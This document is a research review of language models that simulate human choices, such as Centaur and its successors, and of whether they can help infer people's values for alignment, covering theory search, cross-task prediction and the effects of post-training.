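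Language models' lack of human memory limits matters for alignment because such limits cause many human mistakes. A shopper may forget the delivery charge, but a language model can access the whole transcript. The model can learn from data how often people forget in a familiar experiment, but it has no built-in reason to expect forgetting in a new one.

One answer to the demand for a theory is to use Centaur to look for one. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested whether theories found this way also describe people. The team includes developers of Centaur and one of the critics who found its simulations poor. In their task, a participant chooses between two products with up to five ratings each, and knows how reliable each rating is. The search began with two simple theories. In one, people choose the product that does better on the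 most reliable rating where the two differ. In the other, they choose the product that does better on more ratings.

In each of 25 cycles run without human participation, language models designed experiments for which the two current theories made different predictions, Centaur simulated the participants, and the theory that fitted worse was rewritten or replaced. Jagadish and colleagues then tested the final theories on ten experiments with people.

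| Theory | Mean squared error on human choices | Typical error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Most reliable differing rating decides | 0.110 | 33 |
| Count the wins | 0.161 | 40 |
| Best theory found with Centaur | 0.021 | 14 |
| Second theory found with Centaur | 0.034 | 18 |
| Theories found with people in the same kind of search | 0.018 | 13 |

The theories in the last row had an advantage, because the search that produced them used these same ten experiments. In the best theory found with Centaur, people go through the ratings from the most to the least reliable and stop at the first rating where one product is far enough ahead. If there is no such rating, they add up all the differences, giving more weight to the more reliable ratings.

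According to Jagadish and colleagues, a flawed simulator was good enough because Centaur only has to be right about the patterns that distinguish the competing theories. They also list conditions that probably helped. Psych-101 contains a simpler version of the same task, with ratings of only 0 or 1. Participants get no feedback and each choice is independent of the last, so the sequential behaviour that Centaur simulates badly never arises. They recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments differ more from Centaur's training data. The result comes from a single search on one kind of task, and the two starting theories are easy to outperform.

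An explicit theory has an advantage over Centaur for inferring values because it separates how much weight a person gives each rating from the rule that makes them stop looking, which Centaur's adapters don't do. This separation lets a researcher ask whether stopping early is a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

### One person in several tasks

Centaur's training data never linked one person's choices across tasks. In October 2026, Asano and colleagues trained Cross-Centaur on a dataset that does, Cross-Psych-101. The model receives a description of one task, everything a person did in it, and a description of a second task, then predicts the person's choices in the second. Asano and colleagues started with a language model smaller than Centaur, with 8 billion parameters, and trained it first on Psych-101 and then on the linked tasks. They compare Cross-Centaur with this smaller model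 trained only on Psych-101, not with the original Centaur.

For new participants, the second stage reduced the loss on every combination of task types, by between 0.04 and 0.08 when the two tasks differed. But the model had also learned about the tasks themselves during this stage. To isolate what it had learned about individuals, Asano and colleagues replaced a participant's behaviour on the first task with another person's. In tasks about risk and delay, this raised the loss from 0.790 to 0.858, so having the right person's history increased the typical probability the model gave to their actual choice from 42% to 45%. In tasks about sorting and estimating, the loss rose by only 0.006.

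People's behaviour in one task therefore carries only a little information about their behaviour in another, though that behaviour still seems more useful than a description of the person. When Binz and colleagues (2026) gave language models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores, the predictions barely changed.

The gains shrank on tasks that Asano and colleagues had withheld from training. Cross-Centaur did better than the first-stage model on nine of the twelve tasks and worse on three, one of which was a choice between gambles. Its average advantage was 0.006. Its average loss was 1.01 on withheld tasks and 0.92 on familiar ones, but this gap is hard to interpret because the first-stage model's loss rose by the same amount. If the first-stage model was trained only on Psych-101, withholding a task from the later data could not have affected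 it, and the withheld test data may have been harder to predict.

Cross-Centaur shows that something about a person carries over between tasks, but not whether it is their values or their planner. A person who shares money in one game and contributes to a common fund in another is probably acting on the same value in both. A person who answers carelessly in both games has the same fault in their planner. Either pattern would improve the predictions.

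### How rational language models expect people to be

An assistant that interprets people's choices will usually be a general-purpose language model, not one trained on psychology experiments. In 2024, Ryan Liu and others found that general-purpose models assume people are more rational than they are. When predicting choices between gambles, the models matched the option with the higher average payoff more closely than they matched people's actual choices. People tend to make the same assumption about each other, and the models' inferences about what someone wanted closely matched those of human judges. An assistant's inferences could therefore seem sensible while overestimating how rational people are, as the judges did.

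Newer models seem to have moved further from human behaviour, although the evidence comes from different tests. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, the larger successor to Psych-101, to compare models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a predictor of text into a helpful assistant. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and the decline grew from one generation to the next. In Alibaba's Qwen models, it was 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Before post-training, each generation predicted people better than the last.

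Post-training did the most damage in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that models learn people's heuristics and biases from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Post-trained models also give more extreme probabilities, but this does not fully explain the damage, because their single best guess did not become more accurate either.

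Other studies examine what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason step by step maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 recent models choices between a standard and a premium product. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat than when it was described as routine. A theory of human choice explains this by a shift of attention from price to quality, but only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both parts of that shift.

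None of these three studies repeats the 2024 test by asking recent models what they expect people to do. A model could maximise expected gains itself and still predict accurately that people won't. The results from Psych-201 come closest, and they give no reason to think the problem has gone away. They also suggest that developers could fix it by post-training the assistant as usual and having it consult a separate model of people, such as Centaur, because an assistant can predict human mistakes without making them.

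### Using such a model to infer values

Chiron, the language model that Ye and colleagues released in November 2026, scores people on 109 characteristics based on what they have written or answered. These include the Schwartz values, psychologists' standard list of broad aims such as security and achievement. Chiron's scores had an average correlation of 0.39 with people's own reports, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for leading general-purpose models. However, the nine characteristics in that comparison were personality traits, emotions and symptoms such as depression, not values. The scores are also not a reward function, because an assistant could not tell from someone's strong concern for security whether their refusal of a particular gamble was a mistake.

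Centaur could also be used more directly, as the planner. A researcher would write each candidate reward function into the transcript, for example by stating what a token is worth to the participant, and use Centaur to calculate the probability of the person's choices under that reward function. Bayes' rule would then give the probability of each reward function given those choices, as in the methods that fit named biases.

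Neither Binz and colleagues nor Asano and colleagues tested their models this way. The method would work only if Centaur's predictions changed correctly when the stated reward changed. The experiments with altered transcripts suggest that this depends on where the reward appears. Models trained on Psych-101 rely heavily on what participants see and earn in each round, but predict almost as well without the instructions. A goal that appears only in the instructions might therefore have too little effect on the predictions.

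Reliance on earlier choices could also weaken the inference. Suppose someone picks the same option ten times, and Centaur gives the first choice a probability of 80% under one reward function and 40% under another. Because it now has earlier choices to predict from, it gives each later choice 90% under both. The odds between the two reward functions stay at 2 to 1 after all ten choices. A planner that ignored history and kept the original probabilities would put them at 1,024 to 1. Centaur's odds would be right for someone who repeats choices out of habit, like the commuter who keeps taking the slower route, but would leave out nine pieces of evidence about someone who thinks afresh each time.
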